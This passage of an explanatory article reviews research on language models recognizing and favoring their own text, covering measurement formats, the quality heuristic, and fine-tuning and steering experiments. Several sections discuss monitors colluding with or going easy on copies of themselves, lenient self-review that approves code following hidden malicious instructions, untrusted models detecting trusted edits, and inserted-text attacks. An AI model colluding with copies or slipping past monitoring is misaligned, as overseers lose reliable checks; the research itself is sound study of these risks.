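# Training and steering language models to recognize, or not recognize, their own text

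## What is self-recognition in a language model, and why would anyone change it?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Some models can distinguish their own output from text by people or other models with better-than-chance accuracy. Researchers call this ability self-recognition, and since 2024 several groups have tried to strengthen or weaken it.

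Suppose a model and a journalist each summarize the same news article in one sentence. Later, someone opens a new conversation with the model, pastes in the article and both summaries without labels, and asks which one the model wrote. If the model answers correctly well over half the time across many articles, it has some self-recognition. If it tends to pick its own summary when asked which is better, it shows self-preference. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked three models both questions, using articles from two news collections. They use "self" to mean only that the same underlying model produced the text, which doesn't imply an inner sense of identity or consciousness.

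The model has to judge whether it wrote a text without remembering writing it. The new conversation contains no record of the earlier one, so the model can use only what is in the text. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' cognitive abilities, describes self-recognition as attribution without recall, based on statistical regularities in the writing. The closest human case is a columnist who reads an unsigned paragraph and thinks it sounds like her own work.

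Self-recognition and self-preference can each exist without the other. A judge (a language model that scores or compares texts) might favor phrasing that it finds predictable, which would include its own. It would then prefer its own summaries even if it could not identify them as its own. Another judge might identify its own summary every time and still choose one written by a journalist.

A model can also be right to favor its own text, since that text is sometimes better. The worrying case is harmful self-preference, where the model favors its own text even though an independent standard, such as an answer key or a test that runs the code, shows that the other text is better.

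Self-preference also has to be distinguished from a general preference for model-written text. A model that prefers its own summary to a journalist's may just like chatbot prose, and a comparison with human writing alone can't separate the two. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analyzed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions by people and descriptions by each of the five. GPT-4's product descriptions won 77% to 95% of the time, whichever model was choosing, while human judges picked them 36% of the time. Across products, paper abstracts and films, models favored their own text by only about two additional percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so that figure may not hold for current ones, but tests of current models still need to separate the two preferences.

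### How a chat model is made, and two ways to alter it

Developers build a chat model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict how each document in an enormous quantity of text continues. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of document in almost any voice. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that in post-training, developers give the model dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the weights further to make the assistant's replies more helpful and accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the two main methods as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a specific set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which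 it is rewarded for good outputs and penalized for bad ones.

Language models seem to acquire self-recognition during post-training. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that the chat version of a small open model could distinguish its own writing from human writing, while the base version could not. They think the chat model draws on experience with its own outputs, which it acquired during post-training. That explanation may be too simple, because G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, followed a different model through its training stages and saw a related signal appear after supervised fine-tuning, when a model can learn entirely from text it did not write. They cannot fully explain why.

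There are two ways to change this ability in a finished model. One is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples, such as pairs of summaries with the correct author marked. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the effect persists in every later conversation, and it can also change behavior that the examples don't cover. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that one fine-tuning recipe that reduced self-recognition to chance also worsened misbehavior that a separate round of training had introduced.

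The other tool edits the model's internal state while it runs, without changing the weights. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each word or word fragment, the model keeps a list of numbers, which can be tens of thousands long in a large model. Every layer reads from this list and adds its results to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because the layers pass information to one another through it.

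Since the layers work by adding to the residual stream, a researcher can also add a steering vector, a list of numbers of the same length that pushes the stream in a chosen direction. The usual way to make one, which *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes, is to run the model on two groups of examples that differ in the property of interest, average the internal activity for each group, and subtract one average from the other. Ackerman and Panickssery did this with texts by the model and texts by people. Adding the resulting vector led the model to claim that it had written a text, and subtracting the vector led the model to deny writing it. Researchers can also project a direction out, which means deleting the part of the internal activity that lies along it. With either method, the model behaves as it did before once the editing stops.

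### Why authorship matters to a judge or a monitor

Language models now do much of the checking of other models. They grade benchmark answers, supply the scores from which other models learn, and watch AI agents for dangerous actions. Often the same model does the work and checks it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes coding assistants that review their own changes to a program, and tool-using assistants that decide whether their own proposed actions are safe.

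A model that favors its own work when judging text can distort both benchmarks and training. Panickssery and colleagues note that a model's benchmark rating can rise merely because the model resembles the judge. In training, biased scores give weaker supervision to the models most like the scorer, and the bias can compound when a model learns from its own feedback.

Self-recognition could also help a model that is being checked. Some proposed safeguards have a weaker, trusted model rewrite part of a stronger, untrusted model's output. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* that the untrusted model could notice the changes if it had reliable self-recognition.

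Some people want models to be better at recognizing their own text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) argues that a model cannot be accountable for outputs that it does not recognize as its own, and finds that most models do poorly at recognizing them. This argument looks weak, because a developer can check the logs to see who wrote what. A better reason, which Ackerman and Panickssery mention, is defense against malicious prompts. Some attacks insert text into the conversation as though the model had already written it, and a model that could tell the text was not its own might resist.

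The larger worry on the other side is collusion, which here means that a model fails in its assigned role as judge or monitor because of its interaction with another model, in this case a copy of itself. This definition includes a monitor that approves a copy's dangerous code because the style is familiar, even without a plan or secret agreement, though most people would reserve the word for something more deliberate.

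Self-recognition might lead to collusion in three steps. A monitor recognizes that a copy of itself wrote the text it is reviewing, favors the text for that reason, and becomes so biased that it lets the copy's misconduct through. Each step is a hypothesis, and some are better supported than others.

It is uncertain whether a working monitor would recognize a copy of itself at all. St. Amand and colleagues tested up to 21 models and found that accuracy varied greatly with the kind of text and how they presented it. They also found that models tend to claim the better-looking text as their own, which is called the quality heuristic. A strong model that follows this heuristic will often identify its own text correctly without recognizing it, because its text often looks better.

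Much of the evidence that recognition causes favoritism is correlational. Panickssery and colleagues found that self-preference rose along with recognition when they fine-tuned models on authorship questions, but they said this did not prove causation. St. Amand and colleagues later trained three models to recognize their own text and used them as judges. Two of them generally ranked their own text higher than before, most clearly when the training resembled the judging task. The third ranked its own text lower than before in five of seven training conditions.

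The step from favoritism to collusion has the least support. Scoring one's own prose a little too high is very different from covering up a copy's sabotage. A model could also grade essays fairly and still, on recognizing a copy in a high-stakes setting, keep quiet for strategic reasons. Khullar and colleagues found that monitors were lenient toward their own actions. In one setting, a monitor became five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files. But they think it unlikely that this leniency has the same causes as deliberate collusion between scheming models, even if the consequences look similar.

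### Carrying, reporting and acting on authorship

"The model knows that it wrote this" can mean at least three things. The model's internal activity may carry information about authorship, differing between its own text and other text. The model may report that information correctly when asked. It may also act on that information by scoring, approving or flagging its own text differently. A model can do one of these without the others, and an intervention can change one without changing the rest.

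G. and Lindsey have the clearest evidence that a model can carry information about whether a text is its own without reporting it. They collected five chat models' answers to the same 20 prompts, had every model read all the answers, and measured how widely each model spread probability over possible next words as it read. A narrower spread means more confidence, and all five models were most confident on their own answers, though nobody had asked them about authorship. The base version of one of the models showed no such gap on the same texts. This may not count as recognition, because familiar wording alone could raise a model's confidence without the model representing the text as its own.

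The researchers then tested whether the model could report that someone else had written part of its answer. They supplied the opening words, let the model continue, and asked it afterwards whether the opening had been supplied. It was often right. When they replaced its stored representation of the question with one from a different question, so that the answer no longer matched what the model had apparently set out to write about, its report flipped. Swapping only the part of the representation that lay along the internal directions for surprise and confidence had no effect on the report, while swapping only the rest reproduced the full effect. The explicit report therefore appears to use a different mechanism from the confidence signal. The experiment covered one model and eight pairs of simple prompts, and it tested whether the model could detect a planted opening, not whether it could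 recognize a finished text as its own.

That last difference matters for judges. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that models may recognize their outputs by checking them against their earlier intentions. But a judge that reads a copy's essay in a new conversation has no earlier intentions to check the essay against.

A model can also be able to report that it wrote something without judging it any differently. Khullar and colleagues presented the same action to models in different ways. Models rated the action as safer when it appeared in the conversation as their own previous turn, but telling them outright that they had written it did not, by itself, make them more lenient.

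The same gap makes the effects of interventions hard to interpret. If researchers fine-tune a model on authorship questions with random answers until it does no better than guessing, they have changed what it reports, but its internal activity may still differ between its own text and everyone else's. A probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity, might still detect the difference. Similarly, if steering stops a judge from favoring its own summaries, it might still be able to pick them out when asked.

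This leaves two practical questions. The first is whether raising or lowering a model's self-recognition also raises or lowers its self-preference. The second is whether an intervention that stops a model from recognizing its own text removes the ability or only its expression. The second is more serious for a monitor, because a monitor that still carries the information could treat a copy's work differently even if it failed every test of whether it can identify the author.

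## How is self-recognition measured, and how good are models at it untrained?

To tell whether an intervention raised or lowered self-recognition, researchers need to measure it before and after. Nearly all of them do this by asking the model who wrote a text. The results depend heavily on how they ask, and the same model can score close to perfect on one test and no better than chance on another.

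### Scoring the answers

In the pairwise format, the model gets two responses to the same request, one of them its own, and picks the one it wrote. Guessing gives 50%. Many models tend to pick the first text, or the second, regardless of which is theirs, so researchers usually ask about each pair twice, with the order reversed, and average the results. Suppose a model picks its own text 70% of the time when that text comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. Its score is (70% + 50%) / 2 = 60%. A model that always picks the first text is right in only one of the two orders, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

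Averaging keeps position bias from inflating a model's score, but a strong bias can still hide the model's ability to recognize its own text. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice as a comparison between two noisy scores, one for each text. Let δ be the average advantage of the model's own text and β the bonus that a text gets for being in the favored position. If the noise in each score has a variance of 1, the model picks its own text with probability Φ((δ + β)/√2) when that text is in the favored position and Φ((δ − β)/√2) when it isn't, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example above, δ and β are both about 0.37. Without position bias the model would score 60%, which matches the average. But if β rises to 3 while δ stays the same, the two rates become 99% and 3%, and their average is 51%, close to chance even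 though the model is as good at recognizing its text as before.

A model's position bias can change with the number of answers it chooses from. Davidson and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro had no position bias with two answers but strongly favored the last one with three or five. In the models they examined closely, longer answers made an existing bias stronger.

In the individual format, the model sees one text and says whether it wrote it. The main problem is that a model may tend to say yes, or tend to say no, whatever the text. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the model's accuracy on its own texts with its accuracy on other texts. A model that says yes to 80% of its own texts and 70% of other texts is right on 80% of its own and 30% of the others, so its balanced accuracy is 55%. A model that always says no gets 50%. St. Amand and colleagues correct for this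 bias, and they also swap the digits that stand for yes and no, in case a model tends to answer "1" whatever it stands for.

The individual format resembles monitoring, where a model usually reviews one piece of work at a time. It is also easy to add to a study of something else. For example, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine judges whether they had written each output in its tests.

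Some measurements don't involve asking the model. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) trained a classifier on models' internal activity and found that it could separate a model's own news summaries from human ones, even very short ones. The confidence signal that G. and Lindsey found is essentially absent in models with about 2 billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion. The experiments on training and steering, however, mostly report models' answers.

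### Human text is the easy comparison

A recognition score also depends on who wrote the other text. *AwarenessBench* adapts a task by Laine and colleagues in which the model continues a 128-character opening and researchers pair its continuation with the original human one. Researchers then show the model one of these pairs, with the writers labeled "Entity 1" and "Entity 2". In one version of the task, the model has to identify which entity it is. In the other, it gets a new pair and has to match each text to an entity. Guessing gives 50%, and the three people in a pilot study scored 100%.

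The matching version doesn't require self-recognition, because anyone who can compare styles could do it. Even the version where the model must say which entity it is may only require it to identify itself as a chatbot and recognize chatbot prose.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) shows how much a model's score depends on whose writing its own is compared with. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, read one-sentence news summaries one at a time and said whether it had written them. It gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own summaries, and a probability near zero for human ones. On those figures, its balanced accuracy against human writing would be about 93%. But it was about as confident that it had written summaries by its own base version and by other chat models, so against those it would score close to 50%. There were only about 30 summaries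 of each kind, but the contrast is too large for that to matter much.

G. also had the same model write summaries in character. Asked later, in its ordinary assistant role, the model gave a probability of 0.89 that it had written the librarian's summaries and 0.05 that it had written the pirate's. The same weights produced both, so by the usual definition the model was wrong about the pirate. G. concludes that the model is recognizing the assistant character that post-training gave it. That seems right, and it suggests that a model might have trouble recognizing text from a copy of itself working under unusual instructions.

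### Two negative results

The two best-known sceptical studies tested whether models could tell their own text from other models' text. Davidson and colleagues adapted the security questions that banks use to check a customer's identity, such as the name of a first teacher. They asked ten leading models of early 2024 to write questions whose answers would let them recognize themselves. All ten models then answered a sample of these questions without being told their purpose. The researchers removed answers that named the model that wrote them, then showed each model its own answer alongside one, two or four others and asked it to pick its own. Each model made more than 45,000 such choices.

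Some models did well on some questions, but none showed a general ability. Instead, the models roughly shared a ranking of answers. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, picked its own answer over one from OpenAI's weaker GPT-3.5 about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's about 30% of the time. The pattern was much the same when the models were asked which answer they preferred, with no mention of authorship. The researchers concluded that models asked to find their own answer look for the best one.

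Two further checks suggest what the models were using. First, accuracy was often highest when an answer had a telltale opening. With answers limited to about 100 words, Opus scored 82% when there was a preamble and 62% when there was neither a preamble nor a partial refusal. Second, many results moved toward 50% when a model had to choose between answers to two different questions, with the questions hidden. This change should preserve a model's style but make it hard to judge which answer is better, so the result favors the explanation based on quality. However, Opus's 62% on plain answers could still reflect some recognition.

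In *Know Thyself?*, Bai and colleagues tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500. Every model then read all 1,000 texts of each length and said whether it had written each one. Since a model had written only a tenth of the texts, it could be right 90% of the time by always saying no. Average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, and most models would have done better by always saying no.

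That comparison can hide a real ability. Suppose a model sees 1,000 texts, 100 of them its own, and claims 60% of its own texts and 20% of the others. It gets 60 + 720 = 780 right, well below 90%, but its balanced accuracy is 70%, which is better than chance. The models in the study were probably not that good. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's claims that are correct with the share of its own texts that it claims, were all below 30%, and a model that claimed every text would get 18%. These results don't rule out a weak ability in some of the models.

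The models also had strong biases in how they answered. GPT-5, Grok and two others almost never claimed to have written a text. GPT-5's written reasoning included a statement that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain. GLM claimed nearly half of the texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly denied writing short texts and claimed long ones.

In a second task, the models had to name the author from a list of all ten. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, while random guessing would give 10%. They named a GPT or Claude model in 94.0% of their answers on the short texts and 97.7% on the long ones, though these models had written only 40% of the texts. In their reasoning, models often described the GPT and Claude families as top-tier and associated good writing with them. The task also requires a model to know its own name. GPT-5 at one point dismissed "gpt-5" as a made-up entry, reasoning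 that no such model had been released.

### The same models in several formats

St. Amand and colleagues argue that the earlier studies measured different things and so don't contradict each other. To show this, they varied the test while keeping the models and texts the same. They had 21 models from seven developers respond to 250 prompts of four kinds: summarizing how-to articles, answering everyday chatbot requests, answering questions on sensitive topics, and writing code. They asked the models about authorship in both the pairwise and the individual format. They also either quoted the text in the user's message, as it would appear to a model acting as a judge, or inserted it as the model's own previous reply, as it would appear if someone had tampered with the conversation.

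Models generally did better with pairs than with single texts, and better with quoted text than with text presented as their own earlier turns. With pairs of quoted texts, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 80% or more on all four kinds of task, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.0 80B reached about 95% on the summaries. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored significantly below 50% on several tasks. With single texts, most models were much closer to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first place to eighth and Qwen from third to twelfth, while GPT-4.1 did well in both formats.

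Models unsurprisingly score higher on pairs, since a pair gives them more text and lets them look for differences. But a pair also makes it easy to see which text is better, and that matters a great deal.

### The quality heuristic

A model that couldn't tell its own text from another model's would be right half the time. A score well below 50% therefore means that the model can tell the two apart but picks the other model's text as its own. A weak model would score this way if it followed the quality heuristic and claimed whichever text looked better, since that would usually be the other model's.

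To test it, St. Amand and colleagues measured quality independently of the judges, using Elo scores from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A model's score depends on how often it wins and against whom, and on the usual Elo scale a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. For each pairing, the researchers subtracted the score of the model that wrote the other text from the judge's score.

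Judges identified their own text more often when they had a larger Elo lead over the other model. Depending on the format, this lead explained 23% to 34% of the variance in a judge's accuracy within one kind of task. For quoted pairs, each additional 100 Elo points was associated with an increase in accuracy of about 15 percentage points. For quoted single texts, the increase was about 6 percentage points, partly because only half of the score in that format depends on the other model's texts.

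Claude Opus 4.1 and the much smaller GPT-4o Mini are 130 Elo points apart. Based on the fitted line for quoted pairs, Opus would pick out its own text from GPT-4o Mini's about 92% of the time, and GPT-4o Mini would pick out its own from Opus's about 38% of the time. Davidson and colleagues saw similar results between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5.

The researchers also used almost the same prompts to ask which text was better, without mentioning authorship. In the pairwise format, how often a model identified its own text was strongly correlated with how often it preferred that text, with an R² of 0.61 to 0.89 depending on the kind of task. (An R² of 1 would mean either rate could be predicted perfectly from the other.) For single texts, R² ranged from 0.04 to 0.75.

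That correlation alone could mean that models prefer text because they recognize it as their own. The Elo result is harder to explain this way, because favoring its own text wouldn't lead a weak model to pick a stronger model's text as its own. A difference in style wouldn't explain the result either. It might make a weak model's text easier to tell apart, but it wouldn't push the model's accuracy below 50% against a stronger one.

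So quality explains much of these scores. To see whether it explains all of them, St. Amand and colleagues used the same fit to estimate each judge's accuracy against a writer with an equal Elo score.

| How the model sees the text | Judges fitted above 50% | Judges whose 95% interval is wholly above 50% | Average fitted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two texts, quoted | 21 of 23 | 17 | 60% |
| One text, quoted | 19 of 23 | 19 | 54% |
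| Two texts, as its own turns | 12 of 12 | 9 | 60% |
| One text, as its own turn | 8 of 12 | 8 | 52% |

Most judges score above chance, usually by a small margin. On quoted pairs, Qwen 3.0 80B scores 78%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 75% and Claude Opus 4.1 72%. On quoted single texts, Opus drops to 62% and the other two to 51%.

Some of what is left over is probably real self-recognition, but two models with equal Elo scores can still differ a lot on a particular kind of task. The study also didn't control for the correctness or length of answers, and Ackerman and Panickssery had found that an older Llama model relied partly on length. A more basic problem is that Elo scores reflect people's preferences, which may differ from the model's. A model that prefers its own style can correctly pick its text over an equally rated model's by claiming the one it prefers, without recognizing who wrote either. When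 St. Amand and colleagues kept only pairs of models within 20 Elo points of each other, some judges remained above chance, but few pairs were left and many came from the same developer.

### Newer models, and what a changed score can mean

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested some later ones, though newer models have come out since. They inserted replies into the model's side of a conversation, arguing for an option the model normally rejects, and then asked whether someone had inserted them. Claude Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 55% to 68%, depending on where the text was. It never flagged a reply it had written itself, but it flagged only 9% to 35% of the inserted ones. With stronger prompting, it flagged 95% of the inserted replies in its reasoning. Much of the low score therefore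 came from a bias against reporting that a text wasn't its own.

Results on longer transcripts were just as uneven. Opus 4.5 could tell its own coding sessions from other models' but was near chance on ordinary chats, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5.2 and Gemini models claimed successful coding sessions as their own more readily than failed ones, which looks like the quality heuristic again. Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing almost every coding session, including most of its own successful ones. The testing software had left hidden formatting tags in some of GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence about the author, and removing them changed the results substantially.

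In experiments that try to change self-recognition, a score can move for reasons that have little to do with recognition. If fine-tuning raises GPT-4o Mini's accuracy against Opus from 38% to 50%, the model may have only stopped claiming the better answer, without learning anything about its own writing. According to the same fit, Opus could fall from 92% to 72% against GPT-4o Mini just by no longer favoring the better answer, which would look like a partial loss of self-recognition. Training could also make a cautious model commit itself more often, as stronger prompting did with Opus 4.5. If an intervention makes a model claim every text, it will claim 100% of its own texts, but its balanced accuracy will drop to 50%.

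Balanced scoring deals with the last of these, and asking the model about quality on the same pairs helps with the first. The most informative cases are those where a model says the other text is better but still correctly identifies its own, since neither the quality heuristic nor a preference for its own style would lead it to do that.

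## Does training a model to recognize its own text make it favor that text?

Training a model to recognize its own text usually makes it favor that text, though the effect depends on the model and on how the model is asked to judge. Two teams tested this by fine-tuning models on questions about authorship and then asking them which text was better.

### Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on news summaries

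Panickssery and colleagues ran the earlier experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and a small chat version of Meta's Llama 2, both now several generations old. They drew 1,000 articles, with human-written summaries, from each of two news collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail (CNN for short). The models summarized each XSUM article in a single sentence of up to 30 words and each CNN article in three or four highlights of fewer than 20 words each. The researchers used 500 articles from each collection for training and the other 500 for testing.

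Each training example contained an article and two summaries, one written by the model being trained and the other by a person or another model in the study. The prompt asked which summary the model had written and told it to reply with only "1" or "2". Training adjusted the weights to lower a loss computed only on that digit. For each example, the loss was −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct digit. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. Llama 2 went through the examples once, and GPT-3.5 was trained on them through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The researchers also trained versions of both models on only 2 or 10 examples.

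The recognition score in this study is an average confidence, not a count of correct answers. With the usual two orders, the score for a pair is

s = ½ [P("1" when its own summary comes first) + P("2" when its own summary comes second)].

A model scores 1 if it gives the right answer with complete confidence both times. The self-preference score uses the same formula, but the prompt asks which summary the model prefers. The instructions at the start of the conversation, the two summaries and the requirement to answer with a single digit stay the same.

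Here are the main results for GPT-3.5. Each row is a separately trained version of the model.

| What the model learned to answer | XSUM: recognition | XSUM: preference | CNN: recognition | CNN: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Which is yours? (500 XSUM articles) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Which is yours? (500 CNN articles) | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
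| Which is longer? (CNN) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Which has more vowels? (CNN) | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Which is easier to read? (CNN) | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Always "1" (either collection) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A random digit (either collection) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Training raised GPT-3.5's accuracy at recognizing its own text from near chance to near perfect on the collection it was trained on. Its preferences changed just as much. Before training, it preferred its own CNN highlights in both orders on 15% of pairs and the other source's in both orders on 33%. On the remaining pairs, its choice depended on the order. After training on CNN articles, it preferred its own on 96% of pairs and the other source's on 1%.

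Quality can't explain that much favoritism. Panickssery and colleagues paid 20 people to compare summaries by the three models in the study, and they preferred GPT-4's to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time. If the CNN preference score of 0.97 weights the three other sources equally, the trained GPT-3.5 must have scored at least 0.91 against GPT-4. The human raters' preferences would give it a score of about 0.43.

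The learning also carried over from one collection to the other. GPT-3.5 scored 0.74 on CNN after training on XSUM, and 0.76 on XSUM after training on CNN. Length alone can't explain this, because GPT-3.5's own summaries were evidently shorter than the alternatives in CNN and slightly longer in XSUM. The version trained to pick the longer summary scored only 0.17 for choosing its own on CNN, but 0.57 on XSUM. A model that had only learned from CNN to pick the shorter summary would have scored below 0.5 on XSUM.

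The results for Llama 2 are much less convincing. Panickssery and colleagues write that both models exceeded 90% accuracy after training on 500 examples, but in their detailed results no version of Llama 2 trained on authorship scores above 0.80. After training on 500 XSUM articles, it scores 0.45 for recognition on XSUM and 0.79 on CNN, which would mean it learned to recognize its own text better in the collection it hadn't seen. Yet a separate count of its answers shows that it was right in both orders of presentation on 65% of the XSUM pairs and wrong in both on only 8%, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.45.

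The figures for the version of Llama 2 that learned to answer "1" to everything contradict each other more plainly. On CNN it has a recognition score of 0.95, though it gave the same digit in both orders on 98% of pairs. A model that gives the same digit in both orders assigns the correct answer a probability above 0.5 in one order and below 0.5 in the other, so its average for the pair can't exceed 0.75. One of the two figures must therefore be wrong, and the case for the linear trend depends mostly on GPT-3.5.

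### The line and the control trainings

Across all versions of GPT-3.5, recognition and preference rose and fell together. Panickssery and colleagues describe the relationship as linear, and the two scores are also close in value, never differing by more than 0.10 in any version on either collection. They also agree on individual pairs. Kendall's τ measures whether a model prefers its own text more strongly on the pairs where it is more confident about authorship, with 1 for complete agreement and 0 for none. For untrained GPT-3.5, τ was 0.41 on XSUM and 0.37 on CNN. It rose to 0.74 and 0.82 after training on XSUM, and to 0.65 and 0.42 after training on CNN. Llama 2 showed no consistent rise, but its τ was at least 0.50 throughout.

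To check for side effects of the fine-tuning itself, the researchers trained other versions on the control tasks in the table. Some compared the same kind of summaries by length, vowel count or a standard readability formula, and others learned to give a constant or random digit. All fell on the same line as the versions trained to recognize authorship.

These control trainings also lowered recognition. The researchers describe fine-tuning models to increase or decrease self-recognition, but they didn't train any version to misidentify its own text. Every GPT-3.5 recognition score below 0.45 came from a control task. The lowest, 0.17, came from the version that had learned to pick the longer CNN summary. It probably kept picking the longer summary whatever the question was, and so picked the other source's, because its own were usually shorter.

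That version could still tell the texts apart about as consistently as a model that scores 0.83, but it identified the wrong one as its own. The low end of the line therefore shows what happens when a model claims other text, not what happens when it can't tell the texts apart. The versions that scored exactly 0.5 aren't much help either. GPT-3.5 with random training answers favored the same digit in both orders on every pair, for both questions. *Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment* describes a later use of random labels on authorship questions.

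In the first version of their paper, Panickssery and colleagues anticipated an objection to the length training. If training on length changes both recognition and preference, perhaps length explains both changes and recognition doesn't affect preference. They replied that a model might recognize its own text partly by its length. If so, training the model to attend to length would also change recognition, which would fit their hypothesis. The reply is fair, but it makes the controls less useful as a test, because the hypothesis can then fit either result. If a control task changes both scores, the task may involve a cue to authorship, and a task that changes neither score also fits.

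The two scores are nearly equal, which is also a reason for caution, because they would be nearly equal if the model had learned to answer any question about two summaries in the same way. Some of the fine-tuned models had in fact overfit to answering with digits, and produced only "1" and "2" when asked to write a summary.

The results for single summaries help here because the two questions have different kinds of answers in that format. GPT-3.5 answered yes or no when asked whether it had written a summary, and rated the summary's quality from 1 to 5. The researchers turned each kind of answer into a score by dividing the value for the model's own summary by the sum of the values for that summary and the other source's. A score of 0.5 means the model treated the two alike. For ratings, the highest possible score is 5/(5 + 1), or 0.83.

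After training on XSUM pairs, GPT-3.5's preference for its own XSUM summaries, with each summary rated separately, rose by very different amounts depending on who had written the other summary. Against human summaries, its preference score rose from 0.53 to 0.75, which corresponds to rating its own roughly three times as high. Against Claude 2, whose summaries were not in the training set, the score rose from 0.50 to 0.60, and against GPT-4 it rose from 0.50 to 0.53. So the training did more than teach GPT-3.5 to reply with a certain digit, but much of what it added here was a tendency to rate human summaries low.

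On single XSUM summaries, training on CNN pairs raised the model's recognition score against Claude 2 from 0.51 to 0.69, but its preference score only from 0.50 to 0.52. Against human summaries, the trained model scored 0.89 on recognition and 0.66 on preference. Panickssery and colleagues claim a strong linear correlation between recognition and preference only for pairs, and these figures support that restriction.

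### Newer models and unfamiliar formats

St. Amand and colleagues trained three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B (an open model from OpenAI) and Qwen 3.0 30B, and tested them more widely. The last number in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of weights. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For a d × k weight matrix W, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r limits how complicated the correction can be. At the rank of 32 they used, adapting a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix means learning about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

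The training needed very little data. Each training set had 100 samples, with equal amounts of the model's own text and another model's text. Eighty samples were for training and 20 for checking progress. The model went through the training samples 20 times in batches of 16, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. If each sample counts as one example, this makes five updates per pass and about 100 in all.

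The researchers trained seven separate versions of each model. Four were trained on responses to everyday chatbot requests, one for each of the four ways the team presented text in its tests of untrained models. The other three were trained on pairs of quoted texts from the other kinds of task: how-to summaries, sensitive questions and code. The researchers then tested each version on formats and tasks it had not trained on.

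The table shows the average change in accuracy after training on chatbot responses. The averages exclude the format in which each version was trained. In the two preference rows, accuracy means how often the model favored its own text over the other model's or, when shown one text at a time, accepted its own and rejected the other's.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen 3.0 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
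| Recognition: two texts, quoted | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.56 |
| Recognition: one text, quoted | +0.13 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Recognition: two texts, as its own turns | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.50 |
| Recognition: one text, as its own turn | +0.04 | 0.00 | +0.13 |
| Preference: two texts | +0.31 | +0.05 | +0.47 |
| Preference: one text | +0.17 | +0.12 | +0.05 |

Training in one format generally improved accuracy in the others, but most of the large gains were Qwen's, and GPT-OSS hardly improved. Qwen's accuracy on quoted pairs rose by 0.56. Since accuracy can't exceed 1, it started at 0.44 or lower, so before training Qwen picked the other model's text more often than its own. Part of its gain may therefore come from no longer using the quality heuristic, or whatever else made it pick the wrong text.

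Training on some kinds of task improved recognition on others on average, but the results varied widely. After training on quoted pairs from other tasks, Llama gained 0.54 on the sensitive questions and nothing on code. Qwen gained 0.33 on code but lost 0.28 on the sensitive questions and 0.17 on the summaries. If the training taught a general ability to recognize one's own text, practice on chatbot answers and code would probably not make a model worse at recognizing its own answers to sensitive questions. It seems more likely that the models learned a mixture of cues, some of which are misleading when the task changes.

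Preference for the model's own text rose without any training on preference questions. The median change was +0.25 for pairs and +0.07 for single texts, where the question was whether a response met the model's own standards of quality. The researchers again swapped the answer digits, so a fixed preference for one digit couldn't produce a gain. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only three models and they differed a lot. Llama's preference for its own text in pairs rose by 0.31, while its recognition of quoted pairs rose by only 0.07 in the formats it wasn't trained on.

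### From choosing to ranking

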